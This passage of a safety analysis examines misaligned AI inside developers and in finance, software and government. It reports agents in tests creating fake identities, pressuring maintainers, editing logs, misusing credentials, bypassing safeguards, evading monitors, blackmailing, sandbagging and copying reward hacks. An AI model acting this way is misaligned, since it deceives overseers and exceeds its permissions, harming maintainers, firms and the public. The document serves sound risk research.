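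Publishing a fix can also show attackers where the flaw is. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) had GLM-5.3 study fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. It produced working attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each. Defenders who find a flaw first can therefore lose much of their head start between publishing the fix and delivering it.

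The main objection to restriction is that it leaves out most defenders. Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced tools. Its programme had about 200 organisations in June, or one in a thousand if 200,000 needed access. Those that joined that month had access for less than three months before GLM-5.3 came out. Defenders outside the programme got GLM-5.3 at the same time as attackers.

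Z.ai made a similar argument when it launched GLM-5.3. Baptista and Chen report that the company wanted smaller security teams and open-source developers to have advanced defensive tools, instead of leaving a few closed-model companies in control. Z.ai had a product to promote, but Lindner expects AI-assisted attacks to hit smaller companies disproportionately.

Wider access alone would not have solved the problem. Anthropic says the bottleneck is now checking, reporting and fixing flaws rather than finding them. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, was already spending hours a day on security reports in April, many of them good. If more organisations had used Mythos Preview to search open-source code, maintainers like him would have had even more reports to read. Anthropic donated $4 million directly to open-source security organisations, compared with the $100 million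 it offered in usage credits.

Lambert doubts that the restriction prevented a disaster. In early autumn he argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos's weights had got out in April, since little had visibly changed more than a month after GLM-5.3's release. After a later wave of serious vulnerability disclosures that people called "Black October", he largely stood by his argument but said he was nervous about it.

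The release of GLM-5.3 is weak evidence of what would have happened if Mythos Preview's weights had leaked to attackers in April. By the time GLM-5.3 came out, defenders had spent more than four months using Mythos Preview to find and repair flaws. Most of those flaws would still have been there in April.

### Which safeguards gain and lose value

Refusals are less useful in a model that only approved organisations can use. A hospital's security team may need a model to attack the hospital's own network, and a criminal might make almost the same request. The developer therefore has to rely more on knowing which organisation is asking, whether it owns the systems it wants to test, and which of its staff can use the account.

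| Safeguard | Value under vetted access | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals and filters in the restricted version | Lower | Approved users need help with risky work |
| Finding and banning abusive accounts among millions | Lower | Strangers can't open accounts |
| Customer checks | Higher | A request doesn't reveal who is making it |
| Monitoring of approved users | Higher | An insider passes the customer checks |
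| Supplier security | Higher | Outsiders can get in without becoming customers |
| Protection of model weights | Higher | A thief gains abilities that aren't for sale |

Customer checks would not have stopped the unauthorised access in April, because the failure was at a supplier. A developer therefore needs to set security requirements for its contractors as well as its customers, and test whether both groups meet them. It could also give each organisation access only to the abilities it needs. A hospital's network engineer, for example, does not need help with virology. Anthropic's separate programmes for security teams and life scientists make it easier to limit access in this way.

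Monitoring is harder when customers have good reasons for secrecy. A bank may not want an AI company to store a list of its security weaknesses. By default, Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days to check for misuse. It is preparing a system that would run automated checks on data stored in the customer's own infrastructure. Until that system is ready, some approved security customers that already had no-retention agreements with Anthropic can keep those terms on Mythos 5.2. If an insider at one of those firms misused the model, Anthropic would have less evidence to examine.

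Protecting a model's weights matters more when the public can't use the model at all than when it is widely sold. Stealing a widely sold model's weights would mainly free the thief from its safeguards and monitoring, but someone who stole Mythos Preview's weights in April would have gained a hacking ability that no member of the public could buy. Developers would therefore have the strongest reason to spend on security in the months before open-weight models catch up.

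Public versions such as Fable 5.2 still depend on refusals to keep dangerous help from people outside the approved organisations. Refusals do little for open-weight models, because users can remove them. Removing dangerous material from the training data may last longer, since the model never learns it, but after Moonshot tried this, K3.1 Pro could still solve four out of five exploit tasks. For now, fixing software faster probably protects better against open-weight models than either method.

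## Misaligned AI inside the companies that build it

Narrow adoption would do little to reduce the threat from a misaligned model inside the company that built it, and vetting customers would do nothing, because the threat exists even if the developer is the model's only user. In November 2026 METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. A lack of customers could slow such work by leaving less money for computing power, but it might do so too late to matter.

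### Why the threat needs no customers

AI companies use new models internally before selling them, and some models never go on sale. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR dated each of Anthropic's unreleased models by the day it became available to most employees.

Internal use can also be riskier than a customer's use of the same model. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) points out that a developer may run the model with different safeguards and permissions, give staff and other AI systems privileged access to it, and apply it to the company's most valuable work. A customer's coding agent might be able to edit the customer's website, while a developer's agent might edit the next model's training code, write its training examples, or run experiments on the company's chips. By August 2026, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the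 code that Anthropic merged into its production software, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic judges that misalignment is more likely to cause a catastrophe through the company's own use of its models than through customers' use. Internal use can still harm people outside the company. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), also from Anthropic, describes four incidents in which Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during testing, with no customer involved.

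This threat depends on delegated work, privileges and raw capability, three of the five requirements in the earlier test. Narrow adoption reduces the other two, the number of users and society's reliance on the models, but the threat hardly depends on those.

### How a developer could lose control

Stix and colleagues' main example begins with a scheming model, one that covertly and strategically pursues aims its developer did not intend. The developer doesn't notice, perhaps because the model behaves well in tests, and puts it to work automating AI research. The model might even replace some of the company's safety researchers.

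A misaligned model used inside the company that built it gets access to code, computing power and experiments by doing its job, so it doesn't have to break in. It may also help train and test its successors, which could inherit its aims. If research speeds up a great deal at the same time, people have less time to check each new model. By the time someone finds the misalignment, the company may depend on systems it can't trust to investigate the problem.

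The delegation of research work is the only part of this story that has clearly happened on a large scale. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) studied agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and concluded that they could plausibly have started a small operation without permission but could not have hidden a large one from a company that was actively looking.

The same study found more ordinary misbehaviour. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that on hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions to finish the work or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken drastic action to gain long-term power.

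Ordinary cheating by an AI agent could do serious damage in a research lab. Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a safety flaw in a new model, and the agent instead alters the test so that the model passes. The developer trusts the result and gives the flawed model more freedom. The company is then using a misaligned model to help build its next model, even though the agent had no aim beyond finishing its task.

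### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

How quickly any of this could happen depends partly on how much AI speeds up research. The most detailed public evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and saw internal data on benchmark scores, computing power used for training, staff numbers and AI use. The data included benchmark scores for unreleased models, but METR neither asked for nor received access to the models themselves.

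METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' capabilities on tasks with clear criteria for success about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The table compares METR's estimates with what Anthropic had told the public.

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
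|---|---|
| Anthropic's public report, August | "Significantly" faster, but less than 2 times |
| METR's calculation from an indicator in the private version of that report | 1.97 times |
| METR's main benchmark estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same data, with other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Benchmark estimate including other developers' models | 1.4 times |
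| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

At 1.3 to 3 times the old rate, a year of research brings between about 16 months' and three years' worth of earlier progress. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, which would make progress since then look faster than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

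Outsiders who see only released models would find less acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. He thinks someone looking only at public models could still argue that progress jumped once with Mythos and then returned to its old pace.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If that means 80% of the extra speed, then without AI's help Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but thinks other factors probably contributed to the initial acceleration in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, although researchers told METR they had seen "signs of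 life".

### The evidence nobody else can check

Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. It told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", which is a plausible reason. The public can still check the benchmark calculation, but because of the redactions it has to take METR's word for much of the rest, including why METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI.

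*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This may be the assessment's most important finding for forecasting automated AI research, but it is among the hardest to evaluate because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

Partway through the project, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and improving capabilities. The check would have helped show whether safety research was keeping up.

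METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it used free tokens for data analysis. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose future access by criticising redactions. But Mowshowitz says METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that the team found acceleration because it expected to.

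### What "twice as fast" says about researchers

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it will take as its models improve, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Models cross it when capabilities improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic said in its share-offering prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic already has. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and wrote in a personal capacity.

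Cotra argues that AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves by much more than two times. A model improves because its developer uses more training compute or finds better methods, which have the same effect as more compute. Suppose better methods accounted for a share *s* of the old rate of progress, and growth in training compute continues as before. For overall progress to double, the discovery of better methods has to go faster by a factor

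*x* = 1 + 1/*s*.

*x* is 3 if methods accounted for half of the earlier progress and 2.5 if they accounted for two thirds. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for some uncertainty about the acceleration.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In Cotra's simple model, labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, and the rate of discovery is proportional to

√(labour × computing power for experiments).

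AI therefore has to multiply researchers' labour by 4 to 9, the square of the intended speedup, to make discovery 2 to 3 times as fast without more computing power for experiments. Cotra raises this to about 10 because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. She notes that her figure is close to the 12-fold increase that Anthropic's staff informally report.

That agreement is weak support. Staff who see an agent finish a day's coding in minutes may overestimate how much sooner the next model will be ready. METR criticised the small sample and framing of an earlier Anthropic survey on how staff used the company's models, and pointed to its own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. The tenfold figure also depends on how much past progress came from better methods, and on a model with only two inputs. It would be much lower if the true acceleration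 were 1.3 times.

### Coding, judgement and taste

Faster coding can't fully automate research if people still have to decide what is worth doing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, by adding much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. The time horizon is the length of task that models can complete, measured by how long the task takes people. METR's original study in March 2025 found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. More recently, it has doubled about every four months.

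Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain worse at judgement than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models designed new AI evaluations for METR, whose staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

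Choosing experiments also takes judgement, but AI has overtaken experts at it. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed experiments for a fixed coding agent to run, then drew conclusions from the results. It was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. Efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, which implies that the best model at that time needed roughly four times as much computing power as the best human attempts.

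Both results can be right. A computer can often measure whether an experiment helped, so developers can train models to choose better experiments. It is much harder to measure whether a new evaluation will be useful or an argument is sound, so developers have less to train on. The agents in Kapoor and Narayanan's test had similar trouble judging ideas, and dropped promising ones on poor evidence.

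This difference could be bad for safety. An agent gets clear feedback when it tries to raise a model's score on a coding test, but usually not when it tries to work out whether the model has hidden aims. AI could therefore speed up capabilities work more than alignment work, even in a company that wanted to speed up both equally. The check that Anthropic dropped would have been a first step towards finding out whether this happens, but it would not have settled the question because it concerned computing power, not results.

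### Low risk because of limited ability

METR has agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe is low, but METR's reasons may not hold in the future. In its August report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic argues that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that severe undetected misalignment is unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe in most of the cases it considers.

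Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this case for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

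The review by Jurkovic and colleagues was fairly light. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed what they wrote. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments.

A model that can't carry out a complicated deception is safe for now even if its aims are bad. But developers are working to improve many of the abilities it lacks, such as long-term planning and predicting what people will do, because a good researcher needs them too. If Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast as before, this reason for confidence could disappear twice as fast. Better alignment or safeguards would have to replace it.

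Anthropic's other relevant judgement concerns automated research. METR reviewed it twice in 2026, and became less reassuring:

- In May, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or a less capable Anthropic model causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. But it thought Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, and would probably have disagreed if it had had nothing else to go on. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked how much research could speed up before full automation.
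- In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. But it found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Anthropic had said publicly in August that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research. Privately, the company was less certain. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate was a speedup of just under two times, and that the company thought this was more likely too high than too low but found a figure above two plausible. The public statement was consistent with this estimate but gave readers little idea how close to two the company thought the speedup was.

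### Would fewer customers slow the research?

The best objection to all this is that developers rely partly on customers to pay for the enormous amounts of computing power they need. If frontier models stayed niche, revenue would stop growing, developers would buy fewer chips, and research would slow down whether or not AI was doing it.

Cotra's model suggests that this could matter a lot. If better methods accounted for half of past progress and AI has made their discovery three times as fast, the overall rate of progress has doubled. If training compute then stopped growing, progress would fall to 1.5 times the old rate. If researchers also had only a quarter of the computing power they would otherwise have for experiments, they would find better methods half as fast, and overall progress would fall to 0.75 times the old rate. AI would have to multiply the researchers' labour by another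 factor of four to make up for the lost experiments.

Narrow adoption would limit future growth more than it would reduce existing revenue. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that frontier AI companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and had been growing at a rate of 8 times a year in 2026. Most of OpenAI's and Anthropic's business revenue already comes from a small minority of firms, so today's research budgets grew while use was niche.

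Revenue also seems to have grown faster than the cost of training. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier et al., 2024) estimated that the hardware and energy cost of the largest training runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 each year since 2016. On that trend, the largest runs would cost over $1 billion by 2027. The estimate is old and covers only the final run, not the many experiments before it, so it understates what a developer needs to spend.

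Investors can pay for research before customers do. Anthropic's offering in November 2026 was the largest initial public offering on record, at about $81 billion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). As a hypothetical, suppose a developer could spend that whole sum on computing power for research and needed $20 billion worth in the first year. The money would last four years if annual costs stayed the same, but would run out early in the third year if they grew 2.4 times a year.

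Investors would probably not fund another such offering if they came to believe frontier models would stay niche. They valued Anthropic at roughly $1.75 trillion on the first day of trading, presumably because they expected it to gain many more customers. Google and Meta are less exposed because they can pay for AI research with advertising income.

A developer with few customers could also use its spare computing power to run experiments and research agents, particularly if it had already paid for that capacity. Stix and colleagues argue that even when demand is strong, companies may increasingly cut back outside access for competitive gain, because a model that speeds up research can be worth more inside the company than as a product. In that case, niche use would be a sign that internal research was going well.

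How much the objection matters therefore depends on why use is narrow and how soon AI could automate research. If customers stay away because the models are unreliable, research agents will probably be unreliable too, and both lower revenue and weaker models would reduce the threat. If full automation is ten years away, a long shortage of revenue could delay it considerably. But Mowshowitz cites an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and comes close to automating it fully by the end of that year. Extending such a short trend is a poor way to predict a date, but if Todd's forecast is even roughly right, the money developers already have could last until the most dangerous stage.

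### Safety work that keeps its value

Alignment research on agents that do AI research would be at least as valuable under narrow adoption as under broad adoption. Much of the alignment work on consumer chatbots concerns how they answer people, such as whether they flatter users or give dangerous advice. A research agent may work for days on problems whose answers nobody knows, so its developer needs it to report failed experiments honestly and to stay within its permissions even when exceeding them would help it finish. The agent also has to do this when improving its successor, which may be the task its developer is least able to check.

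Detecting subtle sabotage matters for the same reason. A model might deliberately do slightly worse work on many tasks without making an obvious mistake, which Anthropic's risk report calls "diffuse sandbagging". For example, an agent might try slightly less hard to make models safe than to make them more capable.

It is hard to notice when an agent holds back slightly on safety research. Suppose an agent solves 50% of safety research tasks when it tries its best and 45% when it holds back. A researcher comparing a batch of each would need about 1,560 tasks per batch for an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test. If holding back cut the success rate to 25%, about 55 per batch would be enough. The researcher would also need a batch in which the agent was definitely trying its best. Work on how to obtain one would be useful however many customers the developer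 had.

Developers also need to assess risk before they use a model internally. If they test for safety only shortly before public release, the model may already have spent months working on its successor, and a model that is never released would never be tested. Stix and colleagues recommend that companies test for scheming before internal use, decide which staff need access, and document each model's abilities and safeguards for selected staff and government agencies. Anthropic's August report describes a review before internal deployment, so one developer already assesses risk at this stage.

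One review before deployment won't catch everything, because a developer can later give the model more work, permissions or computing power. METR thinks it is more promising to assess a whole company at regular intervals than to assess one model when it goes on sale. That would suit narrow adoption well, since it doesn't depend on a public release. The frequency of assessments would matter more as research sped up. If the pace of progress really has doubled, an assessor who visits Anthropic every six months will find as much change each time as a yearly visitor would have found before.

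## Misaligned AI in the few sectors that rely on it heavily

If only software firms, banks and government agencies used frontier models heavily, a misaligned model could still harm people who had never used one, because everyone else depends on the programs these organisations write, the money they move and the secrets they guard. The damage from a failure therefore depends on what the system controls as well as on how many firms run it. There is now fairly good evidence, mostly from tests, that agents overstep their limits while doing ordinary work, but much less evidence that heavy users are ready for this.

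### A failure on less than 1% of machines

In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update, unrelated to AI, to software that runs on its customers' computers and monitors them for attacks. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total. Even so, the update grounded flights, forced broadcasters off air and cut customers off from healthcare and banking, as Insurance Journal (2024) reported. Microsoft said this happened because many of the companies using CrowdStrike run critical services.

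CrowdStrike's software ran on only a small share of Windows machines, but it had deep access to each of them, and one update could reach thousands of organisations at about the same time. A coding agent at a firm like this could have the same reach without any customer knowing that the firm used AI.

The outage shows how far a failure can spread, but it wasn't caused by misalignment. People noticed it immediately because the machines stopped working, whereas sabotaged code might run normally for months.

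### How bad code gets out of a software firm

An agent proposes a change to a program. A person or another AI system reviews it, automated tests run, and the firm releases a new version, which customers' computers often install by themselves. If other firms build the program into their own products, any flaw in the change reaches their customers too.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm's programmers propose 200 changes a week and 2% contain a serious flaw. Reviewers catch 80% of the flaws and tests catch half of the rest, so the firm releases about one flaw every two and a half weeks. Agents then raise the number of changes to 1,000 a week with the same 2% flaw rate, and the hurried reviewers catch only half of the flaws. If tests still catch half of the rest, the firm releases five flaws a week. It makes five times as many changes as before and releases more than twelve times as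 many flaws.

Sabotage would be harder to stop than these averages suggest, because an agent could read the tests and write flaws designed to pass them.

The closest thing to a real case happened during testing in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise that the institute ran 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created fake identities to press one of them to approve the code, and, when someone challenged it, edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code.

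The 8% rate can't be applied to ordinary use, because AISI had given the agents open internet access, switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking, and in some runs mistakenly led the agent to think the task had no legitimate solution. But some agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed, and nobody had told them to deceive anyone. AISI found no resulting harm, though it says several cases came close and that avoiding harm in them depended on people being vigilant. If frontier models stayed niche, a maintainer like this one might have to check an agent's work without a comparable model to help.

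In September, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations. Such attacks target software that other people build on.

### When banks share a model

Banks' mistakes do less damage when they differ. If one lender overvalues an office block and another undervalues it, their errors partly cancel out across the financial system, but if both rely on the same model's valuation, the errors add up.

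Statistics gives a simple formula for this. Suppose the errors of *n* firms have a typical size *σ* (their standard deviation), and each pair of firms has a correlation *ρ*, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The typical size of the average error is then

*σ* × √(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*).

Averaging valuations from more lenders does little to improve accuracy if the lenders all rely on the same model, because their errors are then correlated. If each valuation is typically off by 10% and the errors are unrelated, the average of 20 valuations is typically off by about 2.2%, and the average of 100 by 1%. With a correlation of 0.5 between errors, those figures rise to about 7.2% and 7.1%.

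A shared error can also set off a chain of forced sales. If many firms' models respond to the same news by selling, prices fall, and investors who bought with borrowed money have to sell too, which lowers prices further. The losses then reach pension funds and small businesses that don't use AI. A shared model would also have the same unintended aims at every firm that used it. If its training had rewarded it for pleasing its graders, it might give every bank's managers reassuringly low risk figures in the same month.

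The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system for the G20 countries, warned in a November 2024 report that misaligned AI systems could behave in ways that harm financial stability. Finadium's *FSB calls for review of existing regs as AI adoption accelerates* describes the report, which listed correlated markets and dependence on a few suppliers among the main ways AI could increase systemic risk.

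More recently, in a letter published on 31 August 2026, the chair of the Financial Stability Board, Andrew Bailey, warned finance ministers about frontier models, especially their effect on cyber risk (Financial Stability Board, 2026). He wanted financial institutions to be able to recover from an attack and their critical suppliers to be resilient. He also noted that growing use of borrowed money in bond and equity markets, high valuations and optimism about AI could amplify a future fall in prices. Heavy borrowing could also turn an error shared by banks that use the same model into a crash, though his warning wasn't about that case.

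The danger of correlated AI failures in finance is well understood in theory, but its size is uncertain because nobody knows how correlated banks' AI errors are. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board wrote that market correlations and dependence on outside suppliers were particularly hard to monitor, partly because of limited data. Two banks could get different answers from the same model because they give it different instructions and records, while models from different developers could make the same mistake if their training data were similar.

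### Is a misaligned model like a disloyal official?

Governments may be heavy users too. In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (June 2026), Pistillo, Stix and colleagues proposed treating AI models in sensitive government work as the security services treat staff. They define an insider as having authorised access to something valuable and doing harm with it, on purpose or by accident, and argue that AI models now meet both conditions. The US military runs models on classified networks, and its GenAI.mil platform has had more than 1.3 million users. In research settings, models have leaked information, sabotaged work and tried to copy themselves elsewhere.

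Pistillo and colleagues call the resulting risk "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk posed by human staff. They think it may even be higher, because most insider-risk rules refer to people and so don't clearly cover models. They acknowledge that models that misbehave in artificial tests may not do so in use.

The comparison works well for access, because an agency that wouldn't let a new analyst read every file on a network has the same reason not to let an AI agent do so. It also works for accidents, since a careless leak does the same damage whether a person or an AI causes it.

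The comparison with human spies works less well for motives and deterrence. Investigators look for debts, grievances and unexplained wealth, and the threat of prison discourages some people from spying. A model has no bank account to check, and there is little reason to expect the threat of punishment to deter it as it would a person. But an agency can record everything a model does and, before giving it access, put it through thousands of simulated temptations, which it could never do with a recruit.

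The biggest difference between a misaligned model and a disloyal official is the number of copies. Robert Hanssen, an FBI official who spied for Moscow, was one man, while an agency might run a thousand copies of a model, all with the same flaw. Managers would also have a reason to delay withdrawing the model, because doing so could stop work across several departments rather than leave a single vacancy. An agency may therefore learn more about handling misaligned models from the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, in which one faulty software update crashed millions of computers, than from the Hanssen case.

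Pistillo and colleagues recommend testing models in the specific roles they will fill, monitoring them continuously, and limiting the damage they can do if both safeguards fail. These measures make sense even if models are only loosely comparable to staff.

### What agents have done in tests of office work

The best-known demonstration of insider behaviour by AI models is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). Anthropic put 16 models from several developers into fictional companies and gave them access to email. Some of the models learned that the company planned to replace them, or that its goals now conflicted with their instructions. Models from every developer sometimes responded by blackmailing people or leaking secrets. But Anthropic had designed the scenarios to leave few harmless alternatives, and it knew of no such case in real use.

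More recent evidence mostly concerns agents that overstep their authority to finish a job. In July, Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reported that every model sometimes tried to cheat on AISI's cybersecurity tests. AISI counts any prohibited or out-of-scope action taken to reach the goal as cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol did this in 12.6% of tests.

OpenAI has tested its models on work much closer to an ordinary programmer's. Its *Safety overview*, published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, describes a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misalignment as GPT-5.6 Sol (34 versus 73, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*). In one flagged case, the model found a credential and used it to read Slack messages. In another, it changed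 a script to get around a safeguard on a live system.

Thirty-four flags is about one per 1,600 tasks. At that rate, a bank that gave its agents 10,000 similar tasks a day would get about six flags a day. Most would probably be harmless, but someone would have to look at them.

The improvement may also be smaller than it seems. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its written reasoning, and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to. If the flags relied partly on that reasoning, some misbehaviour may have gone unflagged. But results on OpenAI's other alignment tests also improved, so unflagged misbehaviour is unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

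On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, described high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the request without checking back. According to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026), the model did worse than its predecessor at staying within its authorised scope and reporting what it had done. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) called the decision a delay, but OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead.

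OpenAI's tests worked in this case, since they kept the model from customers. But the episode means that a firm can't assume the next version of a model will behave as well as the one it tested, even if only a month separates them. Beaumont reports that GPT-6.1 Astra had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to balance against unauthorised behaviour. Firms want persistence from an agent they leave to work alone for a day. If a few such firms provided most of the revenue, developers might feel more pressure to accept some unauthorised behaviour in exchange for persistence.

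### How cheating spreads between agents

Heavy users often run many agents that read and build on one another's work, so bad behaviour can spread between them. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means passing a check by exploiting a flaw in it. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. The rules prohibited bypassing the tests and required agents to report any task they couldn't complete as specified. An agent cheated if it wrote code designed to pass the faulty test anyway.

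These results are all for one model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. They come from several experiments, so small differences between rows mean little.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat and a teammate's warning | 82% |
| An unmarked cheat and the same warning | 20% |

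Agents seem to copy cheats partly because they treat acceptance as permission. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. Telling lone agents that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted led 30 of 68 to cheat, even though they had no cheat to copy. But agents also learned a working method from the cheat, which would explain why many copied it after a rejection.

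Vaid then linked agents in networks of 256, planted one cheater in each, and let every agent see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. After three more rounds, 12% of agents were cheating if honest agents had posted warnings, compared with 30% if they had not.

The cheating didn't always carry over to a second problem. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference almost disappeared. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. A firm might therefore limit the spread of cheating by restarting its agents with a clean record, although Vaid didn't test this as a remedy.

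The headline numbers warrant some caution because four fifths of the agents were GPT-5.6 Luna, Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task had a faulty test. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that in another study an earlier Claude model copied such cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the ranking of models may depend on the setting.

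Even so, the experiments weaken the case for testing agents one at a time. A bank could find that an agent cheats in 7% of trials, accept that rate, and then run 200 copies on the same code. Light users face less of this risk because a single chatbot has no other agents to imitate.

### Can professional users manage the risk better?

A few large, expert firms should be able to handle misaligned AI better than millions of ordinary users. They have security teams and keep logs, and they can test a model before relying on it and insure against the remaining risks. Regulators can also inspect 50 banks more easily than 50 million people.

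Advice to do these things is much easier to find than evidence that firms do them. Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB consults on sound practices for responsible adoption of AI* (2026) describes 12 practices that the Financial Stability Board proposed in June for financial institutions, including practices on board responsibilities and on managing an AI system from development through to use. The proposals are sensible, but the consultation doesn't show whether institutions follow them.

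AISI's incident tests the reply well because few organisations know more about dangerous AI behaviour. The agents' unauthorised activity began on 25 July. AISI's security team noticed it on 28 July through general monitoring of network traffic, then stopped every run within an hour. AISI's expertise clearly helped it respond, but hadn't led it to watch the agents as they worked. A bank with less knowledge of AI might take longer.

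CrowdStrike's customers were professionals too, and many had capable IT departments, but the update still disabled their machines because they trusted their supplier. Some of the best protection may therefore have to come from suppliers. OpenAI now monitors all outside use of GPT-6 Astra with tools for signs of misalignment, which protects small firms as well as large ones.

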